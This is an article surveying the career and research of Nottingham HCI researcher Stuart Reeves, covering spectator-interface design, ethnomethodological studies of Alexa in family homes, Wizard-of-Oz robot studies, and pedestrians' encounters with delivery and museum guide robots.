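# Stuart Reeves: career, research and views on AI

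## Career, method and research on spectators

Stuart Reeves is a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham in England who studies how people use interactive technology in places such as museums, city streets, homes and workplaces. His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them. Most of his studies are based on close analysis of video and audio recordings.

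Reeves took a first degree in computer science and then a PhD at Nottingham, submitting his thesis in April 2008. Steve Benford and Claire O'Malley supervised it after his first supervisor, Mike Fraser, left for Bristol. He then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Glasgow and at the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute in Nottingham. According to his University of Nottingham staff page, he received a fellowship in 2013 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and became an assistant professor in 2017. He is now an Associate Professor and belongs to the Mixed Reality Lab, where he wrote his thesis. His later work includes studies of voice assistants with Joel Fischer and Martin Porcheron. On his homepage, Reeves lists eight years as an elected member of the university's Senate and asks visitors not to confuse him with an illustrator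 of the same name.

The fellowship concerned the links between academic HCI and design work in industry. Its main finding came from *How UX practitioners produce findings in usability testing* (2019), a study of sessions in which a design team watches people try out a product. Reeves found that the observers decide together, during the test, which of the user's difficulties count as problems.

### Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis

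That finding is typical of ethnomethodology, the sociology behind his work. Ethnomethodology is the study of the practical methods people use to make everyday activity orderly and understandable to one another. In his thesis, *Designing interfaces in public settings*, Reeves (2008) explains it with a queue. A queue has a front, a middle and a back because the people in it keep it that way. Someone who joins at the back shows everybody present that she has recognised the queue and knows how it works, and in doing so helps to keep it going. Ethnomethodologists call such an act accountable, in the sense that others present can see and say what the person is doing.

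Conversation analysts take a similar interest in talk. They study recordings turn by turn to see how each turn builds on and responds to the one before.

In an invented example, Ana presses the screen of a ticket machine and says, "It's not doing anything." After a second, Ben, who is standing behind her, asks, "Did you take your card out?" Ana pulls out the card without a word. A questionnaire might record that the machine confused Ana. A conversation analyst would notice that Ben treats a plain statement as a call for help, that he first waits a moment in which she could have solved the problem herself, and that he phrases his diagnosis as a question. Ana treats the question as an instruction, since she acts on it without answering. The analyst does not have to guess what either of them was thinking, because what each person does next shows how they took the previous move, and the analyst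 can see this just as they could.

The transcripts in Reeves's thesis record the length of silences to a fraction of a second and note gestures alongside the words. The method suits the study of interfaces well because people often work out what a machine is doing aloud and with other people. A few minutes of video can establish that people do something and how they do it, but not how many people do it.

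### Designing the spectator experience

For much of its history, HCI had focused on one user at one machine, and later on colleagues who shared a task. In *Designing the Spectator Experience* (2005), Reeves, Benford and colleagues asked how a spectator should experience someone else's use of a computer. The paper won a best paper award at CHI, a major international HCI conference.

Reeves and colleagues divided interaction into manipulations, which are what the user does, and effects, which are what results. They thought it too crude to separate only private use, such as a personal phone call, from public use, such as an electronic musician's concert, because that doesn't specify which part of the activity other people can perceive. Both terms cover more than a computer's input and output. Manipulations include a pianist's flourish around the keys or putting on a headset, even if no sensor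 registers them. Effects include what happens to the user's own body. For instance, the performance artist Stelarc wired himself to muscle stimulators so that spectators could make his limbs move.

A designer can hide, partly reveal, fully reveal or amplify manipulations or their effects. The paper's chart plots existing systems with manipulations on one axis and effects on the other, and a distinct strategy appears towards each corner.

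Secretive interfaces hide both manipulations and effects. A photo booth does this in public, and the same approach can protect a surprise or keep onlookers from interfering. Expressive interfaces reveal or amplify both. The musician Pamela Z controls electronic instruments with gesture sensors while she sings, which gives an audience far more to watch than turning a knob would. Magical interfaces reveal effects but hide the manipulations behind them. In the performance *Schizophrenic Cyborg*, one person wore a digital display on their torso while another controlled it anonymously.

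In the suspenseful strategy, spectators see the manipulations but have to wait for the effects. The example is the Telescope, a large gallery device that Reeves had helped to build. Visitors could watch someone swing it about and bend down to the eyepiece, but they couldn't see the video inside until they took a turn. Reeves and colleagues thought this might suit theme parks, where the operator wants to entertain the queue without revealing the payoff early. The drawback is that people learn how to use a device by watching others, and a suspenseful design gives them less to learn from.

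Some designs fall between the corners. An artist can scramble the link between what people do and what results, as in the ToneTable. Four people at a time rolled trackballs to disturb a simulated pool of water, and the software responded in ways they could not fully predict. The paper also used the scheme to explain what was wrong with slide presentations in 2005. The projector showed everything on the computer's screen, including alerts and system messages, so a speaker running late could not quietly change a later slide. By the time of the thesis, Apple's Keynote offered the presenter a separate, private display.

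Reeves and colleagues developed the chart by sorting examples, many of them from art and performance. They did not measure what spectators noticed or felt, and they acknowledged that the scheme simplifies. The chart helps a designer see what a given choice conceals and from whom, but it cannot show whether an audience will enjoy the result.

### Four field studies

The 2005 paper concentrates on a performer and the people watching. In his thesis, Reeves subdivides both roles, using studies of four public events. He also renames the "suspenseful" strategy "intriguing". In 2011 Springer published his book, which has the same main title as the thesis. UXmatters' *Stuart Reeves* (2014) lists the book and his fellowship, which was then new.

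The first case is the Telescope, a device shown in *One Rock*, an exhibition in Cumbria about a single boulder in Morecambe Bay. It stood about two metres from a rack of bottles that held microbes and sea life, and through the eyepiece, video seemed to rise out of the bottles. Reeves calls the person at the device a participant and the people looking on an audience, and he is interested in how one becomes the other. When somebody switched on the Telescope's lamp, the rack lit up, visitors turned towards it, and a woman named Jenny in the transcript walked over to the device. A man, Tom, lined up a view for her and handed it over. With another visitor, Sally, he had to adjust the Telescope twice before she saw the video. This shows the drawback of hidden effects, since a helper cannot see what the other person is missing.

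*The Journey into Space* was a storytelling session in which children set off sounds by shining torches. A camera tracked the beams, and a child who stood in the wrong place blocked its view, so the storyteller spent part of her time directing the children around the room. Reeves calls her an actor, meaning a professional who performs in view of the others and guides what participants do.

The last of the four, *Uncle Roy All Around You*, was a game by the arts group Blast Theory that ran in London, Manchester and West Bromwich in 2003 and 2004. Players gave up their phones, money and bags and went out with a handheld computer to find Uncle Roy. One clue, sent to players near a busy footbridge, was to follow a stranger in a white T-shirt. The organisers had planted nobody, and relied on a passer-by happening to wear one or on the player believing that someone there must be. One player later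 reported asking "a bunch of strangers if they were Uncle Roy."

Those strangers are bystanders, people who are near the performance, and even caught up in it, without knowing that it exists. Reeves describes them as outside the performance frame, borrowing the idea of a frame from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who analysed ordinary social life as a kind of theatre. A performance frame is the set of conventions by which people recognise that a performance is going on and tell what belongs to it. Designers can make the frame look bigger than it is, as the T-shirt clue did, or smaller, by passing off their own props as other people's property. For example, Blast Theory left a postcard in the saddlebag of a chained-up bicycle, and a player had to decide whether to reach in and take it.

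The thesis recognises that this can cause harm. An oblivious passer-by may be humiliated or tracked, and a player who has learned to ignore the usual boundaries may walk into a building where the game is not permitted. Reeves's later research also looks at bystanders, in this case pedestrians who encounter delivery robots.

Reeves also divides the frame into three settings. Front-of-house is where newcomers come in and learn what is expected of them, as the players did when they gave up their belongings. Most of the visible action happens centre-stage. Behind-the-scenes is for orchestrators, the staff who keep an event running and usually stay out of sight. In *Uncle Roy* they hid in plain view on benches and street corners, and occasionally one had to intervene. When a player's device needed attention, an orchestrator called Pete became an actor for half a minute, which made the repair part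 of the plot. He walked up, announced that Uncle Roy needed the device, turned to face a wall while he adjusted it, then handed it back and left.

Reeves acknowledges the limits of relying on four events. He chose them partly because they were available, they were temporary, so he could not revisit them, and the cameras recorded only parts of each. He had helped to make the Telescope and watched people use it, but for *Uncle Roy* and the fairground study he worked from recordings that others had made. By then he was also looking for examples of categories he already had in mind, so the later studies illustrate the framework more than they test it. Reeves presents its terms as "sensitising concepts", or suggestions about where to look, and the evidence is adequate for that more modest purpose.

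### The fairground ride

Nearly all of these terms apply to *Fairground: Thrill Laboratory*, a series of six evenings at the Science Museum's Dana Centre in London in October and November 2006, with a different ride outside each week. The most intense ride, the Booster, spun people on a 40-metre arm at up to about 4G. A rider wore a jacket and helmet that transmitted video of the face, sound, acceleration and an electrocardiogram, from which software calculated heart rate. Between 50 and 90 people watched the results on a large projection in an auditorium about 40 metres away. Reeves worked from about fifteen hours of video, seven interviews and data from eighteen riders.

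The event moves around the 2005 chart. During the opening talks the ride stood in darkness behind a plate-glass window, until a host gave the command, the lights came on and the operator spun the ride. This was textbook suspense, because the audience saw the machine but had to imagine what it did to people. Then everyone moved upstairs to a room with small windows and seats that faced away from them. The broadcast there comes close to the chart's magical corner, because the projection enlarged a heartbeat that nobody could ordinarily see, while the movements driving it were largely out of view.

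The audience still needed help to understand the amplified heart trace. An expert named Trevor stood at the screen and followed the peaks with his hand to show how much a resting heart varies. Alan, one of the team, rode first and described what he felt. When his picture froze, a host called Brian told the room that they had lost him, and people laughed. These three were the actors. The orchestrators sat in the dark at the back of the same room, in radio contact with colleagues beside the ride, and worked to keep the wireless link running. They had learned to predict problems from the network's response time. One or two milliseconds indicated a good picture, and anything over twenty made a failure likely.

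Sally, an audience member (not the Sally at the Telescope), won a lottery to ride next. Reeves describes step by step how she became a participant. Two actors led her out to the lawn, where an orchestrator took her aside and stuck electrodes to her skin. Another orchestrator fitted the jacket, had her undo her ponytail so the helmet would fit, and made her count aloud repeatedly for the sound check. Then she waited in the cold until the talks upstairs had finished. She had gathered from Alan's ride that participants are supposed to keep talking, and she did so until the Booster sped up and she started screaming.

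Later that evening, a woman on the ride began calling to the control room. Her microphone fed a single pair of headphones, and she could not tell whether anyone was listening. The orchestrators joked at first that somebody should wave to her, and one proposed that they pretend not to have heard. Then they began to look for signs of real distress in her heart rate, her face on the monitor and the number of times she repeated herself. The event was meant to broadcast fear, so her fear alone did not prove that she was in trouble, and stopping the machine would spoil the ride for everyone else. When she kept shouting for them to stop, they sent a colleague to the operator, the ride slowed, and she said that it was okay.

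Reeves reads the episode as a trade-off between the growing need to act and the drawbacks of acting. That seems right, but his discussion passes over a misreported request in the transcript. The rider had asked the control room to turn the ride off for Nick, the man next to her, saying that *he* was really scared. The orchestrator with the headphones reported that *she* was, and the team went on studying her face. Keeping the technical work out of sight made the show smoother, but it also meant that her request reached the people who could act on it in garbled form and that she could not correct them.

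Reeves has continued to study control rooms. *Back to the control room* (2024), written with Christian Greiffenhagen and Mark Perry, examines a game in which runners streamed live video from the streets to online players. The director's radio announcements dealt with faults, but their more central purpose was artistic direction. A 2026 paper by Greiffenhagen and Reeves looks at how the control room team for such a game handles mistakes. Staff who monitored the runners reported problems to the director, who would often tell the runners what to do without mentioning what had gone wrong or who had caused it.

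### Spectating as an activity

In the thesis, spectators can vote, get in a sensor's way or take over the controls, but for the most part they receive whatever view the designer has arranged. Burak Tekin and Reeves revised this account in *Ways of spectating* (2017), a study of people at home with the Kinect, Microsoft's camera system for controlling video games with the body. Their recordings show spectators taking an active part by coaching the player through a move, criticising technique and praising a move done well.

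The 2005 chart would put such a living room in the expressive corner, since everyone can see both the player's whole body and the screen. Tekin and Reeves take the analysis further. To coach a player, a spectator has to watch the body and the game together, work out what is going wrong, and speak early enough for the player to use the advice. The player's next movement then shows whether they understood it, much as Ana's hand on the card showed how she had understood Ben's question. Tekin and Reeves therefore treat spectating as a skilled activity that people in the room carry out jointly with the player. This means the designer also has to consider whether the game ever pauses long enough for someone on the sofa to say something useful, which the chart has no axis for.

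## Voice assistants in the home

People operate voice assistants by spoken requests, which they usually have to fit into talk that is already going on, much as someone coaching a video game player from the sofa has to find the right moment to speak. Reeves studied how people do this with Martin Porcheron and Joel Fischer, colleagues at the Mixed Reality Lab, and most of their findings come from a single set of recordings.

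For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month. The Echo is a screenless speaker that responds to requests beginning with "Alexa". Three households were couples and two were families with two children. Four households put the Echo in a kitchen or dining area, and one put it in a living room.

The team also built a recorder to stand near the Echo. It ran continuously but kept only the last minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded one more, or longer if somebody used the word again. This let the researchers hear what led up to a request as well as what came after it. Lights showed when the device was recording, and a button turned it off.

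This produced just over six hours of audio containing 883 requests, or about six per household per day. Many of the requests belonged to 185 longer sequences. *Talking with Alexa*, an article by Reeves and Porcheron (2018) in *The Psychologist*, mentions "hundreds of hours" of audio, but the research papers give six, which is more plausible because the recorder discarded everything else. The university's data record, *Voice interfaces in everyday life*, offers anonymised transcripts for download.

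### A request at dinner

All the excerpts in the 2018 paper show one family, whom the researchers call the Kents, about a week after the Echo arrived. Susan and Carl are at dinner on Mother's Day with their children, Liam and Emma, who are around ten. Susan says she would like to play Beat the Intro "in a minute". In this game the Echo plays the first few seconds of a song and the players name it.

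Liam groans, "oh no". Susan says "Alexa" and waits 1.1 seconds, during which Carl quietly says "yeah". She then says "beat the intro". Liam says no again, and Carl reminds him that it is Mother's Day. The game hasn't started. Susan tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff", and Carl adds, "and your green stuff". Susan says "Alexa" twice more, Carl adds, "and your brown stuff", and Susan says "play beat the intro".

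Susan's opening announcement, which has no effect on the Echo, tells the family what she is about to do and gives them a chance to object. This makes her request accountable in the ethnomethodologists' sense. Carl's reminder supports her right to choose the game. It is also skilfully timed, since people pause after the wake word and the Kents have already learned to treat "Alexa" as a complete unit after which someone else can briefly speak. When Emma takes over later, Carl fits a whole question, "is it called beat the intro?", into her 1.3-second pause. At other points the family falls silent while somebody makes a request, which may help the speech recognition and lets everyone hear the response.

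Anyone in the room can operate the Echo, so the family also has to settle who controls it. While Susan looks something up on her phone, Emma says "Alexa". Susan tells her to hold on, but Emma continues more loudly with "resume music", and the music starts. The children have a running joke of playing things their parents don't want to hear.

Porcheron and colleagues chose these excerpts as clear examples of practices they found across the five homes. They do not report how often each practice occurred, and leave it to later research to confirm or refute their findings.

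Porcheron and colleagues base their doubts about "conversational" interfaces on what the family does with the Echo's responses. After the game, Susan says, "Alexa, set us a family quiz." The response is, "Sorry, I can't find the answer to the question I heard," although Susan had given an instruction. Between people, a reply helps to establish what the previous turn was, such as a question or an order. Someone who responds to an order with "are you asking me, or telling me?" puts its status in doubt, and the speaker has to deal with that. The Kents ignore the word "question" and try the request again, treating the response as faulty output. The researchers conclude that the conversation takes place among the family, who work the Echo's output into it.

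When the Echo fails to respond, Emma explains the failure to her family by saying, "she didn't like that." This could be taken as speaking of the Echo as a person, but she is talking to her family about it. The evidence therefore supports a claim about how the Kents treated this device, but it can't show whether a machine could ever take part in a conversation. The 2018 paper sets that question aside, and Reeves takes it up in later work.

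Ordinary manners still apply when people talk to a machine, as another household's New Year's party shows. Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer (2019), in *This Is Not What We Wanted*, describe how the host, Nikos, says "Alexa" and a woman named Isabel completes the request with "play some New Year's music". The Echo plays instrumental jazz. Isabel laughs and says, "Alexa, this is not what we wanted," as a joke for the others in the room. Nikos tells the Echo to shut up, and Isabel announces to it that he apologises for being so rude. She is teasing Nikos, since people answer to one another for what they say aloud, even to a speaker. When the Echo says "hi there", nobody returns the greeting, and Nikos tells it to stop. Its logs later showed that it had mistranscribed the request, but the guests could not tell this from its response.

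### Keeping talk moving

Progressivity is conversation analysts' term for the preference for keeping talk moving. Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson showed that people prefer answers over responses that don't answer, and that someone who can't answer often explains why. If the person asked fails to reply, somebody else may answer, because getting an answer matters more than who gives it.

In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design* (2019), Fischer, Reeves and colleagues looked for the same preference in the Echo recordings. They divided each exchange into a request, the device's response and the user's next action, which shows how the user judged the response. In one exchange, a man called Rob asks for a radio station, All FM. After 3.3 seconds the Echo names the station and plays it, and Rob says nothing because there is nothing left to do. Only a minority of the exchanges went this smoothly,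 though the paper gives no figure.

The family quiz shows what happens when a response doesn't help people correct their request. After Susan's attempt failed, Emma repeated the request almost word for word and got another message about a question. Liam added "please", which made the others laugh, and Carl shortened the request to "family quiz". The Echo probably didn't recognise "set" as a way to start a game, but none of the error messages indicated this. Eventually Carl happened to try "enable", and Susan shouted "YES!" when the Echo offered Neil Family Quiz.

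An error message that indicates why a request failed can help people recover. When Rob asks for white noise, drawing out the word "start", the voice assistant responds, "sorry, I'm having trouble understanding". He waits almost three seconds and repeats the request with a shorter "start", and it works. Fischer and colleagues think the message led him to treat his pronunciation as the problem. That is plausible, but many people would repeat themselves more clearly after any failure, and one case cannot show which explanation is right.

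A wrong guess can also be useful. When Emma asks for Beat the Intro, the Echo responds, "you want to hear a station for b b intro, right?" She can now tell how the software interpreted her words and has something definite to reject. She says no, and the exchange ends quickly. Fischer and colleagues count this as progress, in the sense that it moves the exchange forward, though the family is no closer to playing the game.

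They advise designers to consider what a user could do next with each response. A message that repeats the words the system recognised makes the fault easier to find, while a shorter one lets the user try again sooner. Horizon CDT's *Getting it done with a voice interface* (2020), a blog post from a doctoral training centre at Nottingham, contrasts this approach with the marketing-led "personas" that companies give their assistants. Fischer and colleagues call their findings preliminary because Alexa's command-and-response format limited what they could observe. They also note that Stivers and Robinson studied questions that ask for information, whereas people often give a device instructions.

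For a 2022 paper, Krishika Khemani and Reeves interviewed nine experienced designers of voice interfaces about design guidelines. They concluded that researchers need to think harder about how guidelines fit into practical design work.

### Conversation-sensitive design

In *Conversation considered harmful?* (2019), Reeves drew on these findings to question the term "conversational design". He thought it blurred the difference between building a machine that can converse as people do and using conversation as a loose metaphor for a style of interface. He pointed out that people can talk to a cat or a voice recorder without expecting to be understood, but "conversation" implies that both sides understand each other. In his view, the word therefore encourages unrealistic expectations among researchers, designers and users.

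Reeves preferred "conversation-sensitive design", which means designing a device to fit into and around the conversations people are already having. At the Kents' table, the design would have to allow for Carl's remarks in the gap after "Alexa", and for Susan having to justify a request to her son before she makes it. The family did the work of fitting the Echo into their dinner, and Reeves argued that accounts of AI tend to leave such work out.

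Reeves did not think better technology would solve the problem. He cited the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had studied people using a photocopier with an AI help system more than thirty years earlier. The machine had access to very little of what its users could see and say, so its instructions diverged from what they were doing. Reeves expected the same kind of gap to persist. He also thought machine learning was unlikely to overcome the deeper difficulty that the meaning of a turn in conversation depends on how the next speaker treats it.

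Part of this argument has dated. Reeves wrote that the systems of 2019 offered only "pre-configured ways to treat conversational phenomena". That was a fair description of Alexa, which matched requests to a limited set of commands. It was also fair of the chatbots that Teresa Castle-Green, Reeves and colleagues discussed in 2020, when designers relied mainly on decision trees. Assistants built on large language models compose a reply to what the user has said, keep track of earlier turns and can ask about unclear requests. They can easily treat "set us a family quiz" and "enable family quiz" as the same request, which suggests that the limits of the older technology caused much of the Kents' rewording.

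The findings about the people in the room depend less on the software. Everyone nearby can still hear a spoken request, and a parent and child can still want different music. The assistant can still mishear a request, however capable the language model that receives the transcript. But these are inferences from the older recordings. Reeves's publication list, which runs to 2026, includes no home study of a voice assistant built on a large language model.

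In *Can AI explain AI?* (2024), Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues offer a partial test, using typed questions. In 2023 they recorded 77 people trying to understand a simulation in which cats learn to dodge falling hot dogs. A chatbot based on GPT-4 appeared beside the simulation to explain it. One woman wondered aloud whether the AI was playing for the hot dogs or the cats. Her husband typed, "who do you want to be the winner?" The chatbot replied that it had no preferences and that the aim was to watch the AI-controlled cats improve. She read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI "plays for cats".

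Unlike the Echo's error messages, the reply was fluent and relevant, but the couple still had to decide what to make of it. Klowait and colleagues found that the chatbot worked as an explainer only when people actively engaged with it as a partner, which they sometimes did. This supports Reeves's practice of looking at how people treat a machine, but weakens his 2019 generalisation that users do not treat these systems as part of a conversation.

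### The person behind the robot

Another long-standing way to study machines that understand more than current technology allows is to have a person secretly do the understanding. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the novel's wizard, who turns out to be a man working a machine from behind a curtain. Horizon CDT's *Performing the Wizards of Oz* (2020) describes the machine's apparent intelligence as "a mirage". In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) examined how their own team produced such an illusion.

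Twenty-one people, one at a time, gave spoken instructions to a robot vacuum cleaner in a food chemistry laboratory in 2019. One researcher stood beside the participant and explained five cleaning and scheduling tasks. Another, the Wizard, sat in the same room with a laptop and a tablet and appeared only to observe. The Wizard listened to each request, chose where to send the robot and composed what its synthetic voice said, although the robot could steer itself around an area.

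When one participant says, "robovac, move forward and clean," the Wizard opens a prepared reply with a blank for the location, types "forward" and sends it with one hand while reaching over to start the robot with the other. The reply comes about four seconds after the request. The Wizard had already selected the area in front of the robot, because most people chose it first. The original script did not count "move" as a valid instruction, but the Wizard had decided on the spot to accept it when an earlier participant used it. The team kept such decisions on sticky notes so that later participants would be treated the same way.

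Porcheron and colleagues' results show how much judgement it took to make even a simple voice-controlled vacuum cleaner seem automatic. Some of the Wizard's work covered for the robot's limitations. The stop button could make the robot lose track of its position, so the Wizard instead pressed the button that sent it back to its base. The robot paused for about half a minute before returning, which made it look to the participant as if it had obeyed. Because the researchers were studying a deliberate illusion, their results cannot show how much hidden labour a commercial product needs.

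The Wizard could also make mistakes. After stopping the robot, a different participant says, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." The Wizard is about to announce that the robot will return to its base, but instead sends "sorry, I don't understand your request". According to the script, the reply to a cleaning request without a location should have been "where should I clean?" Porcheron and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an error. They suggest that the Wizard was trying to respond as a typical language system would, and thought the participant was starting a kind of step-by-step guidance that the study did not support.

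Later in that session the robot stalls. The researcher beside the participant says aloud that it seems to be having a problem, and the Wizard types "I have a problem" for the robot to say. The participant hears the robot report a fault, but the researcher knows that a colleague is confirming it. Pete's repair in *Uncle Roy* similarly became part of the show. The researcher adjusts the speaker on top of the robot, then announces that they will give the next instruction themselves, so the Wizard knows to obey it. The robot sets off again.

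## Robots in public places and face recognition at a hotel

In the vacuum cleaner study, two researchers were there to help the robot. A delivery robot travels alone, and it gets down a busy street partly because strangers make room for it. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) examines how people do this. Hannah Pelikan works at Linköping University in Sweden, and Marina Cantarutti was then at the University of York. The paper won a best paper award at that year's ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction.

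The robots belong to Starship Technologies. Each has six wheels, is about knee-high, weighs around 35 kg and navigates with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and GPS. A customer orders through an app, a worker at the shop or café loads the robot, and the customer unlocks its lid with their phone when it arrives.

Reeves and Cantarutti filmed delivery robots on three days between August 2022 and March 2023 in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They either ordered deliveries and walked with the robot or followed any robot they came across. The 2024 paper reports about 12 hours of video, while a later paper reports about six for the same three days, possibly because two cameras were running at once. Pelikan checked the observations against a week of fieldwork in Tallinn.

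### Granting passage

Some people reacted openly to the robots. One pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot, another pulled a robot's antenna, and some children blocked the way while they inspected one. Most people paid the robots little obvious attention. Pelikan and colleagues were more interested in these people, because they had often changed what they were doing to let a robot through.

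In one such encounter, which lasts ten seconds, a man delivering food to a restaurant is putting a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a robot approaches. He looks at it and pulls his trolley back. The robot stops, then turns right. He keeps watching it, shifts his position and draws the trolley further in as the robot rolls forward. The robot swerves briefly to the left before making a larger right turn, so he pulls in the front of the trolley as well. He returns to his cones only when the robot has room to pass, then looks back to check that it is clearing the trolley.

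Pelikan and colleagues describe this as people granting robots passage. The man was using that bit of pavement first, but he worked out where the robot was heading, interrupted his job and cleared a path, revising his guess each time it changed direction. The researchers call such efforts accommodation work. They add that accommodation does not imply acceptance, since people can make room for a robot they would rather not have there.

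A window cleaner also makes room for the robot by stopping work and stepping aside. Most people would hurry through the gap, but the robot seems to slow down, perhaps because the space is narrow. "Come on, then," he says, possibly for the benefit of the researcher filming, and then "hurry up", as he gives it a little kick. The recording shows that he was waiting for the robot to take the space he had offered, though a tally of robot abuse might include the kick.

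Objects also delayed the robots. Wheelie bins repeatedly held one up for between 30 seconds and more than a minute, and scaffolding stopped another for a minute. A local resident who sees a row of bins knows that it is collection day and that the bins will soon be gone, but the robots had no information about the street's routines.

Pelikan and colleagues warn against too rigidly applying labels such as "bystander", a term from Reeves's thesis. To the window cleaner, the robot is incidental. In Horizon Digital Economy Research's news item about the study, *New Study finds invisible 'human work' allows robots to deliver*, Reeves says that designers "tend to put the robot at the heart of the space".

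### Do pedestrians and robots collaborate?

Engineers often describe people and robots that share a task as collaborating. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) returned to the street recordings to see whether the word fits how pedestrians follow, overtake, pass and cross paths with robots.

Following a robot is awkward. In one case, a pedestrian with a shopping bag keeps a steady distance behind a robot for about 12 seconds. The robot then slows, drifts left and brakes so hard that its back wheels leave the ground. The pedestrian stops, throwing out an arm for balance, and begins to step around the left side, but the robot sets off again. They overtake it on the right, just before a road crossing. The researchers saw no obstruction that would explain the stop.

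Pedestrians walking towards a robot usually gave way early. Three people walking together on a wide pavement curve around the robot and then regroup. Two others on a narrow pavement move into single file and squeeze between a post and the kerb. Reeves and colleagues contrast the group going around the robot with a custom that the sociologists Ryave and Schenkein described, in which a person walking alone goes around people who are visibly together. In another recording, someone pushing a buggy steers close to the shop fronts to leave space, but the robot keeps moving towards that side. The person has to stop, and blows out their cheeks in exasperation once the robot has room to go by.

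Reeves and colleagues conclude that people do a lot of work to produce something that only looks like collaboration. The pedestrians anticipate the robot and adjust to it, but the robot does not adjust to them in the same way. The researchers considered dropping the word "collaboration" for these encounters, or marking it with an asterisk, but preferred to describe directly what people do, for instance as accommodation.

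One objection is that a robot also contributes by stopping. The paper's examples partly support this, since the robot brakes in five of the six encounters. In one, a pedestrian walks almost straight at a robot, which stops abruptly, and the pedestrian passes with only a slight change of course. The braking made the encounter safer, whether or not the robot understood the social conventions of walking on a pavement.

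In the encounter at the entrance to a shopping centre, one pedestrian cuts across the robot's path and it brakes. A second pedestrian, who has already stopped to let the robot go first, takes the braking as an invitation and starts to cross. The robot then moves off again towards the path of the second pedestrian, who hurries out of the way. The stop had helped the second pedestrian only because they treated it as an offer to let them cross. A person who had deliberately given way would normally have waited for them to finish crossing.

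The evidence therefore supports the claim that people and robots coordinate asymmetrically, but it is weaker support for any claim about who does most of the coordinating. Reeves and colleagues chose clear examples of close encounters and did not count how often each side gave way. They also could not tell when a remote human operator had taken over, so a person may have done some of the robot's driving.

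Better design could relieve people of some of the work of accommodating robots. In *Making sense of public space for robot design* (2025), Reeves, Pelikan and Bilge Mutlu ask designers to consider a place's local character, physical layout and activities, and how people there relate to one another. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, an analysis of 117 TikTok videos and their comments, suggests that robots could help to negotiate a path, explain unexpected behaviour and signal when they need assistance. Reeves and colleagues are more doubtful, because every encounter is partly new and nobody can plan for all of them. That is a good reason to expect some accommodation work to remain. But staying still until the second pedestrian had crossed would be an improvement, and would not require a robot to understand street life fully.

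### Following a robot through a museum

Visitors on a robot-led tour have to follow the robot, which requires closer coordination than letting it pass. For *On Being Guided* (2026), Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues ran such a tour for a week in a public gallery. They used the Temi, a commercially available wheeled robot about a metre tall with a touchscreen. The tour took around 15 minutes and had six stops across three rooms. At each stop, the robot presented information about an exhibit, and the visitor tapped "Next Stop" when ready to move on. The team filmed ten tours, six with one visitor and four with two, and recorded 49 moves between stops.

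The button creates the first difficulty, because visitors have to stand in front of the robot to press it, where it may be about to drive. In every recorded case they made space. They typically tapped the screen, stepped away, waited until they could see where the robot was going and then followed it. One visitor backed up against an exhibit, let the robot pass and followed at a comfortable distance. Another stepped forward while the robot was still turning, found it heading towards the same side, and had to stop and line up again. Visitors got in the way more often at the early stops. Some began to keep several metres away as they walked, or to go behind the robot as soon as they had tapped the screen.

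Once they were moving, visitors had to match the robot's pace, because it did not adjust to theirs. Couples also tried to stay together. In a narrow archway, another visitor stepped aside for the robot and the couple following it.

Following the robot could also make people feel responsible for it. When it drove very close behind someone taking a photograph, one of the pair on the tour pointed to it as the photographer turned round. Other followers apologised to people the robot had disturbed. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues point out that it would be absurd for visitors to do this on behalf of a human guide.

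Visitors then had to recognise when they had arrived. At the first exhibit on one tour, a couple stopped as soon as the robot did, but they couldn't tell whether it had reached its destination or only paused. They waited, and when it didn't move again they sidestepped around it to see the screen, by which time the presentation was starting.

On another tour, two strangers were standing where the robot was supposed to stop. It moved back and forth until the visitor following it pointed out the robot and the pair stepped aside. The robot began its presentation facing the wall. The strangers moved in to watch, leaving the visitor behind them with a partly blocked view. In a few other cases, bystanders tapped "Next Stop" and took over a robot that somebody was still using.

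Reyes-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that some of these difficulties may be due to the robot's limits. An arrow showing which way it was about to turn might prevent many of the false starts. Strangers in front of an exhibit are a harder problem, because a good guide has to judge whether to wait, begin somewhere else, or ask them to move. The study covers one gallery and small groups over a short period.

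### The Stockholm study

Three days of filming on the streets and a week in a gallery are also too short to show whether people get used to robots or lose patience with them. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, including Reeves, 2026) sets out a two-year study that could. The study follows a Starship fleet in Stockholm, the first in Sweden to operate without people accompanying the robots. The study area includes Södermalm, where the pavements are narrow and crowded and winter brings snow, ice and darkness.

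The researchers plan to film encounters in different seasons and discuss the clips with Starship, the City of Stockholm and the Swedish Transport Agency. They hope to develop recommendations for cities, operators and national policymakers. These discussions give the researchers access to people who can change the rules, but they need careful handling because Starship depends on permits from authorities taking part.

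The 2026 paper reports lessons from the first quarter of the project and problems that the partners raised, but no findings about encounters yet. One legal problem is that Sweden classes the robots as motorised equipment, so a city that used this classification to keep them off very narrow streets would have to ban motorbikes there too. It is also unclear who would be liable if an illegally placed shop sign led to a collision.

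In March 2026 the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI), a partner in the study, gave an early progress report. The project included 15 robots, five of them in the City of Stockholm. The city had received barely any complaints, and the only problem reported was slight congestion outside a warehouse where the robots park. That is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of accommodation work, because someone who spends ten seconds moving a trolley is unlikely to write to the council about it.

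### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

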